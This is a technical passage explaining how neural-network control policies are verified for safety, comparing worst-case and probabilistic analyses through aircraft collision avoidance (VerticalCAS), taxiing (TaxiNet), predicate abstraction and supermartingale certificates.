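For Gaussian noise, the modeller can truncate the distribution by ignoring all values beyond some number of standard deviations c. If the solver proves safety for every noise value within that range, the earlier bound for disturbances that sometimes leave their set applies. It is known as the union bound, and here it gives

P(violation within n steps) ≤ n · P(|Z| > c)

where Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With c = 5, the probability on the right is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Over 1,000 steps, the risk of a violation is therefore at most about 0.0006. If several noise values enter in each step, each of them counts separately.

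A longer run needs only slightly wider limits on the noise. For n independent noise values and an allowed error δ, Modares and colleagues calculate the width as √2 · erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/n)), where erf is the error function. For δ = 0.001, the width is 3.3 standard deviations for one value, 4.9 for a thousand and 6.1 for a million.

The calculation depends heavily on the noise distribution's tails. Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Its probability of exceeding 5 standard deviations is about 0.00085 per step, so the bound for 1,000 independent steps rises from 0.06% with Gaussian noise to 85%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) reports simulations in which bounds calculated for Gaussian noise often failed to reach their stated confidence when the noise had a different distribution. Few datasets are large enough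 to test a claim about events beyond 5 standard deviations, so this part of the model is often an assumption.

Truncating the noise also doesn't stop it from adding up. For the robot that never corrects its course, noise within 5 standard deviations still allows an offset of 500 standard deviations after 100 steps, although the typical offset is about 10 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues compared truncation with a direct probabilistic bound on a two-dimensional system with x′ = −0.93x plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 in each dimension. For 15 steps and 99.9% probability, their formulas give a radius of about 26 with truncation and 6.4 with the direct bound.

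The comparison is slightly unfair because the truncated bound covers all 15 steps together, while the direct bound covers only the last one. But extending the direct bound to all 15 steps raises it only to about 7.0. All 5,000 simulated runs stayed within the direct bound.

*Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) shows that using several different disturbance sets, rather than a single truncated one, can reduce the conservatism. Modares and colleagues instead start with a deliberately large set and use recorded data to find a smaller copy of it that still covers the estimated disturbances.

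### When to use the worst case anyway

An attacker can choose disturbances that add up, so the probability of the same sequence in random noise is irrelevant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) considers an attacker who keeps altering the inputs to a policy's network. The method bounds how much these changes can affect the network's output, then uses control theory to find an invariant set. A budget is reasonable only if something limits the attacker's resources, such as the power of a radio jammer.

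The worst case is also the safer choice when we know the maximum size of the disturbances but not how they depend on each other. In the example where pushes usually keep their direction, a record of individual pushes would show equal numbers to the left and right but not the correlation between them. A worst-case proof is valid whether or not the pushes are correlated. If we have long, continuous recordings, we can instead measure the correlation and include it in a probabilistic model.

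A worst-case model is also sensible when the extra safety margin has little downside. Suppose the policy halves the offset in every step, and Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. For noise up to w, the offset never exceeds 2w. If the robot has 30 cm on each side, the proof covers noise of up to 15 standard deviations. Even for Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, the probability of exceeding this limit over 1,000 steps is below one in a million, so the shape of the tails hardly matters.

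On a path with only 8 cm on each side, the proof covers noise of up to 4 standard deviations and leaves a risk of up to 6% over 1,000 steps. The true risk with independent Gaussian noise is below 5 in a billion. The developer could widen the path to get a stronger proof, but if that is expensive, a probabilistic analysis is better.

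## What happened when the same system was analysed both ways?

Researchers have analysed two aircraft systems with both a worst-case and a probabilistic model of the environment. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses camera images to help steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

### VerticalCAS in the worst case

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and store the score of every possible advisory in a large table, which a neural network can imitate with far less memory. Some of these systems are not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released two simplified versions, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The nine VerticalCAS networks take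 up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and give the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The networks learned from the table instead of by trial and error, but the verification problem is the same as for other policies.

The state of an encounter has five variables:

- the other aircraft's altitude relative to the pilot's own
- the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
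- τ, the number of seconds (at most 40) until the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally
- the previous advisory

The system issues one of nine advisories every second, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advisories must therefore create at least 100 feet of vertical separation by the time τ reaches 0.

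The pilot's response is uncertain. The original MDP gives each advisory an average acceleration with probability 0.5 and two extremes with probability 0.25 each. For their proof, Julian and Kochenderfer replaced these probabilities with a disturbance set whose width depends on a number δ. They expected a proof to need tighter limits than the MDP's, because a worst-case analysis ignores probabilities. The table compares the accelerations in the MDP and the disturbance set, in feet per second squared.

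| Advisory | Range in the original MDP | Range in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 − δ to 3 + δ |
| Do not climb, or descend | about −16.2 to −8.3 | −12.2 ± δ |
| Do not descend, or climb | about 8.3 to 16.2 | 12.2 ± δ |
| Strengthen descent | −16.2 to −10.7 | −13.4 ± δ |
| Strengthen climb | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 ± δ |

The proof also assumes that the intruder flies level, whereas the MDP lets it accelerate by up to an eighth of gravity (about 4 feet per second squared) in either direction.

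Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into 653,600 boxes called cells. They used Reluval, a neural network verifier, to find every advisory the networks can give somewhere in each cell. This took about 5.5 hours of processor time. Their algorithm starts with all the cells at τ = 40, finds every cell that could follow one second later, and repeats this until it reaches a collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing. It also adds intruders that appear late from above or below. The method over-approximates the networks because it assumes that any advisory possible in one part of a cell is possible throughout the cell.

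| δ | Smallest separation at τ = 0 | Smallest separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 feet | 530 feet | Yes |
| 2 | 215 feet | 510 feet | Yes |
| 4 | 113 feet | 420 feet | Yes |
| 5 | 101 feet | 420 feet | Yes |
| 6 | 12 feet | none | No |

With δ = 5, the proof succeeds with a margin of one foot. With δ = 6, a collision is reachable in the model, although the over-approximation could be the cause. With δ = 0, the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached 0, so the aircraft stay apart permanently, even if they continue side by side at the same speed.

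With δ = 5, the proof covers all the accelerations that the original MDP allows after a climb or descend advisory. But for "clear of conflict", it covers only −8 to 8, while the MDP allows −10.7 to 10.7. It also excludes any manoeuvre by the intruder. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the collision probability is zero in the MDP the system was designed for.

### Delayed pilots and turning aircraft

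Pilots may take a few seconds to respond. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a three-second delay by letting the pilot follow any of the recent advisories, and many collisions then became reachable even with δ = 0. For example, the system may tell the pilot to descend below an intruder while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. Once the aircraft is above the intruder, the system reverses its advice, and the pilot may respond late again. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, the collisions were no longer reachable. The worst-case result led directly to a better design without anyone having to estimate how often pilots respond late.

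HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right, was harder to verify. Its proof needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. With δ = 0, meaning the intruder flies straight and the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. A slightly larger δ made a collision reachable. New networks were safe with turn rates that differed from the expected ones by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they achieved this by issuing more alerts.

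These results also depend on the intruder being slower, at 185 feet per second compared with 200 for the pilot's aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety at equal speeds because, as they point out, an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the pilot's aircraft can chase it into a collision.

Julian and Kochenderfer tested sensor error on HorizontalCAS by allowing the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. Reluval then took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. In the model, the system could keep switching between them until the aircraft collided. As they do for pilot delay, they suggest penalising or blocking repeated reversals.

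### VerticalCAS with probabilities

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that reachability analysis does not properly represent random motion, because it marks a state as reachable however unlikely it is. They assigned probabilities to the accelerations of both aircraft. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or do neither. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot's aircraft accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, or downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To represent a short delay, the pilot follows the previous advisory instead of the current one.

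A worst-case analysis of these accelerations would be useless. Every advisory allows the aircraft to accelerate both up and down, so an adversary could keep two aircraft that start at the same altitude within 100 feet of each other. The solver would return SAT for any collision avoidance policy, including a perfect one.

Katz and colleagues also divide the states into cells and use Reluval to find A(c), the set of advisories that the network can give in cell c. They then calculate an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a collision:

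P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′))

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ contains every cell that this outcome could lead to from c after advisory a. A cell with τ = 0 and less than 100 feet of separation has P(c) = 1. The outer maximum takes the worst advisory and the inner one takes the worst next cell, but the sum averages over the random accelerations.

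Suppose the network can advise either climbing or descending in a cell, and each advisory has three possible outcomes. Each outcome can lead to two cells, whose bounds are in brackets:

| Advisory | Outcome with probability 0.5 | Outcome with probability 0.3 | Outcome with probability 0.2 | Average of the worst cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | (0.02, 0.05) | (0.01, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.097 |
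| Descend | (0.01, 0.02) | (0.03, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.065 |

Climbing gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.097. This is higher than the value for descending, so P(c) = 0.097.

We can prove by induction on τ that P(c) is never too low. It is correct at τ = 0. For a larger τ, the network's real advisory is in A(c), and each outcome leads to a state in one of the cells in Cᵢ. By the induction hypothesis, the bounds for those cells are not too low, so taking the largest bound and the worst advisory can only raise the result.

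### From a bound of 100% to a bound of 3%

The bound can be far too high if the cells are large. Katz and colleagues first made the cells smaller wherever the network could give more than one advisory. They then split a cell during the calculation if the bounds for the possible next cells differed by more than a chosen threshold. The table shows the effect on a simplified version in which the intruder always starts out descending at 90 feet per second. The last row adds a similar rule for cells where the risk depends strongly on which advisory the network gives.

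| Threshold for splitting | Cells | Time in seconds | Upper bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with the additional rule | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The network and the probabilities are the same in every row, so the first bound of 100% was almost entirely due to the approximation. A developer who stopped at that bound would have learned nothing about the policy.

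The calculation for the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft are in level flight 40 seconds before they come close, the collision probability is below 4.73%. The highest bound for any encounter starting at 40 seconds is 6.05%, when both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

Katz and colleagues compared these bounds with 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points, and with a probabilistic analysis of the original table. In the cases they plotted, all three methods found high risk in similar situations. The network's bounds were equal to or slightly above the other two estimates, and their high-risk region was slightly larger. The comparison suggests that replacing the table with a network adds little risk in this model. The analysis also exposed a mistake in how the team had generated the policy, which might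 otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The collision risk of up to 4.73% applies only when two aircraft are already about to pass within 500 feet horizontally. It comes from a deliberately pessimistic model in which pilots accelerate the wrong way a fifth of the time. However, the model draws each second's response independently, so the probability that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for five given seconds in a row is only 0.03%. A real pilot who has misheard the advisory may easily do so. The 4.73% is therefore not an upper bound on the risk with real pilots.

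The probabilistic analysis could include manoeuvring intruders and pilots who do the opposite of what they are told, but it needed a probability for every response and the assumption that responses are independent from one second to the next. It also considered only the moment when τ reaches 0, while the earlier proof covered all the time after that. The 2019 networks also differed in that they did not take the intruder's vertical speed as an input.

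Later research still uses these systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks vertical collision avoidance networks against a set of manoeuvres that earlier research proved safe. This gives a guarantee with no time limit and avoids analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study of how to certify neural networks, uses both open systems as test cases.

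### TaxiNet with arbitrary errors

Boeing developed TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a colour photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple controller then decides whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

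For TaxiNet, the uncertainty comes from the camera images, which change with the light and weather. Nobody has an exact mathematical description of all the images the camera could take, and the network is too large for most verifiers. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by assuming the network could report any position and heading at any time. The analysis first confirmed that the system is safe if every report is correct, but with arbitrary reports it can fail after two decisions. If a straight, centred aircraft turns right twice, its heading exceeds 35 degrees.

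This result holds for any network, so it doesn't help the engineers judge TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated which errors the system can tolerate. Their algorithm marks every state that violates a safety limit, then works backwards to find the reports that would make a violation unavoidable. The remaining sequences of reports form the weakest assumption. The system is safe if the network's reports always satisfy this assumption, and can fail otherwise.

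With three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the assumption has only seven, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach from its starting point. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption, which took 82 seconds to compute, has 301.

The engineers can also derive simpler requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network may then report any of these three combinations:

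- near the centre and pointing right
- on the right and roughly straight
- on the right and pointing right

The first two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command in this state. The network can therefore make certain mistakes without endangering the aircraft. The team's industrial partner used these requirements to help specify what the network must do, and they could also be a more relevant test than plain accuracy.

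The assumption can also run as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the reports violate it. In the model, this guarantees safety however inaccurate the network is. But when Păsăreanu and colleagues added measured error rates in PRISM, they found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

We can calculate the first part of this from the published error rates. When the aircraft is straight and centred, the first report makes the controller turn right with probability 29.4%. The aircraft then needs to turn left at once, but the next report fails to trigger this with probability 25.7%. When we add the less likely case of a wrong left turn, the monitor stops the aircraft within two decisions in about 7.7% of runs.

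The guarantee depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the controller commands, which lets the monitor calculate the true position from the starting point and the commands. Wind and slippery ground also affect a real aircraft's movement, so the calculated position would become less accurate over time. A monitor for a real taxiway would also need a disturbance set for the aircraft's movement.

### TaxiNet with measured errors

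The same group also analysed TaxiNet probabilistically. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. The table shows the results for headings.

| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
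| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The PRISM model uses these percentages in place of both the camera and the network. It is a small Markov chain, and PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

The team also tested a guard that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. About 82.1% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If we solve the published chain for a straight, centred aircraft, with and without the error rates for images that pass the guard, the probabilities of breaking either safety limit are:

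| Steering decisions | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 9.1% |

The guard roughly halves the risk over ten decisions, which the worst-case analysis could not have shown. The counts also suggest that the network needs more training on right headings. It recognises left headings much better, possibly because of the camera's position.

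The probabilities depend on the images being representative of future ones and on each image being an independent sample. Independence matters particularly for the guard. The probability that ten independent images all fail is about 3 in 100 million. But if sun glare spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next few too, so the system may abort much more often.

A mistake that never occurred in the data may still be possible. The network didn't report any of the 2,101 left headings as right, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. With 95% confidence, the data only rule out rates above about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final risk. However, their tool could not handle more than a four-step horizon within two hours, and they left out transitions they had not observed.

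The choice of grid also has a large effect. For the same network, the probability of failure within two decisions is 1.0% in this model, which has five positions, and 7.7% in the monitor's model, which has three. In both models, a wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by one position, which is about 3.2 metres in the five-position model and 5.3 metres in the three-position model. In the coarser model, an aircraft that makes one wrong turn and then goes straight leaves the taxiway. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the risk to a real aircraft, but comparisons within one model, such as with and without the guard, are more informative.

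### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach is to train a neural network, called a generator, to produce images for each position and heading. A verifier can then analyse the generator and the controller together as one network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how researchers did this in 2022 for a taxiing aircraft. Two extra inputs to their generator represented variation between images of the same position. They had to replace the generator with a smaller network to make verification possible.

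Two studies extended the worst-case analysis. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) calculates reachable positions over one or two steps at a time, then checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway and whether it moves towards an invariant set around the centre. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) applies a continuous-time analysis to the same system. These methods can cover many more positions than a coarse grid, but their proofs apply only to images the generator can produce.

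*SAVER* (2024), a tool for probabilistic verification by sampling, instead added random Gaussian noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centre line and taxied for 100 metres. It was required to end within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability, and the tool found that it did not meet this requirement. The analysis needed 381 samples for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Independent noise on each pixel is easy to simulate but a poor model of fog or low sun, which alter large parts of the image together.

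The 2026 study used taxiing only to measure how closely its generated images matched images not used in training. It did its verification on emergency braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open.

### Bright and dark images

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, returned to the measured error rates and separated the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each condition and combined stretches of 20 steps. The table gives the highest error probability over two stretches when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting straight and centred.

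| Lighting | Error probability over 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step, although daylight does not change that quickly between photographs. Its risk estimate of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An engineer who saw only this number might conclude that the whole system needs work, when restricting it to good light would remove most of the risk.

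The earlier chain, which also pools all the images, gives a risk of roughly 60% over 40 steps if we continue the calculation without the guard. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier chain treats mistakes about position and heading as independent. Watson and colleagues count the mistakes for each combination of position and heading, so their model includes any connection between the two.

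They also derived a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose the risk in one stretch is at most ε in either light, and this is still true for the aircraft that have come through any stretch safely. The probability of surviving k stretches is then at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order, so the risk is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to check that the condition carries over from one stretch to the next. For TaxiNet, it does with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. In bright light alone, it carries over with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. These starting conditions differ from those in the table.

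This calculation treats the lighting as a worst-case choice and the network's mistakes as random. It doesn't require a forecast of how often the light will change, but it assumes that every stretch is either bright or dark and that the images for each condition are representative. Watson and colleagues warn that the high percentages come from simplified models and should not be taken too literally. They expect lower figures from more accurate models of real systems.

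## How can policies be verified when the states are too many to list?

COOL-MC has to list every state the policy can reach, so it cannot handle very large models or real-valued states directly. Simulation avoids the list, but it gives only an estimate for the start states simulated.

A tool can get guaranteed bounds instead in two ways. It can group similar states and compute probabilities for the groups, as Katz and colleagues did with cells for VerticalCAS. Or it can look for a function that gives every state a score, then use the average change in that score to bound the risk.

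### Grouping states by predicates

A predicate is a linear inequality over the state variables, such as x ≥ 2 or x + y ≤ 1. A list of predicates divides the states into groups, where the states in each group satisfy the same predicates. With m predicates there are at most 2ᵐ groups, however many states there are.

In policy predicate abstraction, Vinzent and colleagues build a small model whose states are these groups. Suppose we use only the predicate x ≥ 3 for the walkway, so offsets 0, 1 and 2 form one upright group. From offset 0 or 1, the robot stays in this group for the next step with probability 1. From offset 2, it stays with probability 0.99 and falls with probability 0.01. The small model doesn't record the exact offset, so it includes both distributions and lets an adversary pick one at every step.

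The worst choice is always the second distribution, as if the robot were at offset 2 all the time. Over 100 steps this gives a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, although the true risk is 0.98%. If we add the predicate x ≥ 2, offset 2 gets its own group. Every group then has a single distribution, the adversary has nothing left to choose, and the result is exactly 0.98%. (Vinzent and colleagues compute risks without a time limit, and for this walkway the answer would be 100% with any grouping.)

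The computed risk can be too high but never too low, because the adversary can always pick the distribution for the robot's real state. The adversary also makes any choices that the original model leaves open. The computed risk is therefore the highest over all adversaries and all permitted start states.

### Finding the transitions that the network allows

The tool cannot run the network on every state in a group, so it uses a solver. For each query, the solver searches for a state in the group where the network picks a given action and the action's outcomes lead to a given combination of groups. If the result is UNSAT, no such state exists, and the transition can be left out of the small model. Each query covers only one step, so it contains only one copy of the network.

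Vinzent and colleagues use Marabou, which was also used to check Aurora, for the parts that involve the network. Their state variables are integers, but Marabou runs faster when it treats them as real numbers. If no real-valued solution exists, there is no integer solution either, so an exact check is needed only when Marabou finds a real-valued one.

Earlier versions of the method, from 2022 to 2024, used the same groups and networks but no probabilities. In two of the test tasks, the policies had trained with random outcomes, but the verifier treated each outcome as a worst-case choice. Each query identified one next group, whereas a query in the probabilistic version identifies the next groups for all outcomes together. Identifying them together added little time in the experiments, probably because most actions have only a few possible outcomes.

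### Why counterexamples are harder to check

The tool starts with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest. If the computed risk is at or below the permitted limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, either the policy is unsafe or the groups are too coarse, and the tool has to determine which.

In the worst-case version, the evidence against the policy is one path through the groups of states. A solver checks whether any real run follows that path. If none does, the tool adds predicates that rule it out and starts again.

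With probabilities, a single path is rarely likely enough to exceed the limit. The tool therefore collects paths, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds it. Even if every one of these paths is real, the total may overstate the risk. Suppose the limit is 20% and the start group contains robots with battery levels from 1 to 10. Two paths to a failure each have probability 15%, but one is possible only from levels below 5 and the other only from levels of 5 or more. They add up to 30%, but every run starts with one battery level, so the real risk is 15% and the policy is safe.

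The paths must therefore all be possible from the same start state. To check this, the tool uses MaxSMT, a form of SMT in which the solver maximises the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. Here the weights are the path probabilities, so the solver finds the start state whose possible paths have the highest total probability. In the example, this total is 15%, so the tool adds a predicate that splits the start group between levels 4 and 5.

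The tool first does this check without the network, which takes less computation. If the total still exceeds the limit, it checks whether the policy's own actions allow these paths from one start state. Few solvers support MaxSMT with neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues test only one of the possible sets of paths. The tool may therefore miss a real counterexample and refine the groups unnecessarily. The final verdict is still correct, and the procedure always ends because every refinement separates some of the finitely many states, but it may take too long to be practical.

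A confirmed set of paths also provides a lower bound on the risk, so the tool can bound the risk from above and below by repeating the check with different limits. In the experiments, it stops when the two bounds are at most 5 percentage points apart.

### Results for block-stacking policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, limiting each to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, and it fails if too many blocks are on the table. In a sliding-tile puzzle, tiles may slip into forbidden positions. In a transport task, a truck that loads more than one package may drop one.

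The tool finished on 16 of the 32. The table shows three policies for Blocksworld with four blocks.

| Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Bounds on the risk of failure | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% to 41% | 18 |
| 32 | 25% to 27% | 33 |
| 64 | 17% to 19% | 7,553 |

A worst-case check could only classify all three policies as unsafe, because each has real runs that fail. The probabilities show that the largest network fails about half as often as the smallest, but proving this took more than two hours for a task with only four blocks.

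In ten of the 16 completed cases, the risk was at least 95%, so a worst-case verdict of "unsafe" would have described those policies fairly. Of the 16 unfinished cases, five ended with bounds less than 30 percentage points apart. Ten others, including all four transport policies, ended with bounds of 10% and 100%, which are too far apart to be much use to a developer.

Much of the difficulty comes from the counterexamples. In eight cases, the tool collected sets of roughly 10,000 paths or more. Policies with a filter that restricts them to the actions available in the current state were especially hard to verify. The tool finished on only four of these 13, compared with 12 of the other 19. The filter makes training easier, but it complicates the transition queries and the counterexamples.

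A developer who only needs to know whether the risk is within a set limit can sometimes get an answer sooner. For one policy with a risk of about 27%, the tool took 399 seconds to confirm that the risk was within a 50% limit when it checked only that limit, and 1,145 seconds when it also tightened the bounds.

### Giving the network to a general model checker

Vinzent and colleagues tried writing the network into the model so that they could use existing model checkers (Storm, PRISM and three others) instead of a special tool. They represented the network as a component that computes its neurons step by step and then triggers the chosen action. Storm, PRISM and one of the other tools do not accept real-valued variables, so for these three the researchers had to round the neuron values, and the rounded network may not always pick the same action as the original.

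Every tool ran out of time or memory on every case, except that Storm solved a six-block case with 16 neurons per layer in 180 seconds. Predicate abstraction took less than 80 seconds on the same case and showed that the risk was at least 95%.

This comparison does not include COOL-MC, which keeps the network outside Storm but would still need to list every state reachable from any permitted start. The experiment is therefore good evidence against putting the network inside the model, but weaker evidence about running the network separately.

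### Boxes for continuous states

Predicate abstraction in this form requires whole-number variables. For real-valued states, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses boxes, which give each variable a range. It tests policies on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policy and the physics are deterministic, but with probability 0.2 a hardware malfunction makes an action "stick" and happen twice.

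This problem is hard because the result has to cover every start angle and speed within a range, which means infinitely many Markov chains. A single known start state would be easy to handle. Each step has two outcomes, so seven steps allow at most 2⁷ = 128 different runs, and one small chain can represent them all.

Their tool, MOSAIC, handles them together in four steps:

1. Take a box of states and add a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the policy picks a given action and positive where it does not.
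2. Compute bounds on that output for the whole box. If they have different signs, cut the box in half and repeat.
3. For each part with a single action, calculate the boxes that the normal and the repeated action lead to, and attach probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
4. Continue from the new boxes until the time limit or a possible failure.

The result is an MDP in which an adversary chooses which part of a box the real state is in. PRISM computes the highest probability of failure in this MDP, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure from any state in the starting box.

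For seven steps, the pendulum needed about 160,000 boxes and roughly 50 minutes of calculation, and the cart needed about 75,000 boxes and roughly 30 minutes. MOSAIC then splits the start boxes whose risk appears too high. After 50 such refinements, the pendulum model had about 225,000 boxes, and more of the start region had a low risk bound. This gives a developer a map of the start states, including a region where the bound is zero, so no pattern of stuck actions can cause a failure within seven steps.

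### Boxes for randomised policies

In their 2022 paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker made the policy random and the hardware reliable. The network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

These probabilities differ from state to state, even within a small box. Suppose the braking score ranges from 1 to 2 across a box, and the accelerating score ranges from 0 to 1. The probability of braking is lowest when both scores are 1, which gives 50%. It is highest when the braking score is 2 and the accelerating score is 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The small model must therefore be an interval MDP, in which the braking transition has a probability between 50% and 88%.

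MILP finds the lowest and highest scores in each region. If the resulting range of probabilities is too wide, the tool samples 1,000 states to find a good place to split the region. Regions can be boxes, octagons, which add diagonal sides, or other shapes with sides in chosen directions. The tool can merge a region into an earlier one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but the bound looser.

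The table compares the loosest and tightest bounds from the published settings. The ball must keep bouncing, and the car under cruise control must not hit the one ahead.

| Benchmark | Steps | Loosest bound (time) | Tightest bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | 63% (30 minutes) | 0% (33 minutes) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 62% (29 minutes) | 3.1% (152 minutes) |
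| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 5.7% (71 minutes) | 5.7% (69 minutes) |

For the ball, changing from boxes to octagons reduced the bound from 63% to zero. As with VerticalCAS, a high bound may result only from the approximation. Bacci and Parker compute no lower bounds, so the risk in the cruise control task could be anywhere from 0% to 3.1%.

The zero risk for the ball may be weaker evidence for the policy than it appears. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so if the risk is exactly zero, no sequence of actions can stop the ball within 20 steps, and any other policy would pass too. A longer test could distinguish between policies, but the step counts in the table are mostly the largest that the tool could handle in three hours.

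Neither study includes random disturbances from the environment, although the later study notes that its model could handle discrete disturbances. Adding them would increase the number of outcomes per step, and the number of regions can grow with every step.

### A score that never rises on average

The groups multiply because the tool follows the system through time. A supermartingale certificate avoids this by considering one step from every state. It is a function V that gives each state a score and satisfies three conditions:

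- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s
- V(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
- the expected score after one step from any safe state s is at most V(s)

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the start. The proof is short. Let Yₙ be the score after n steps, but freeze it at the moment when the run first reaches an unsafe state. The third condition means that the average of Yₙ never rises, so E[Yₙ] ≤ V(s₀). If the run has reached an unsafe state by step n, Yₙ is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

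P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ E[Yₙ] ≤ V(s₀)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound also applies to runs of unlimited length. By the same rule, a gambler who enters a fair casino with 1 dollar and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever having 100 dollars.

Consider a robot that walks away from the edge of a platform. In each step, it moves 1 metre farther away with probability 0.9, or the wind pushes it 1 metre back with probability 0.1. It falls if its distance d from the edge reaches 0. There are infinitely many possible distances, but one formula covers them all:

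V(d) = (1/9)ᵈ

At the edge, V = 1. From any other distance, the expected score after one step is

0.9 · (1/9)ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.1 · (1/9)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵈ · (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)ᵈ

so the score stays the same on average. A robot that starts 3 metres from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 729 chance of ever falling, or about 0.14%. A worst-case solver would find the run with three pushes in a row and return SAT.

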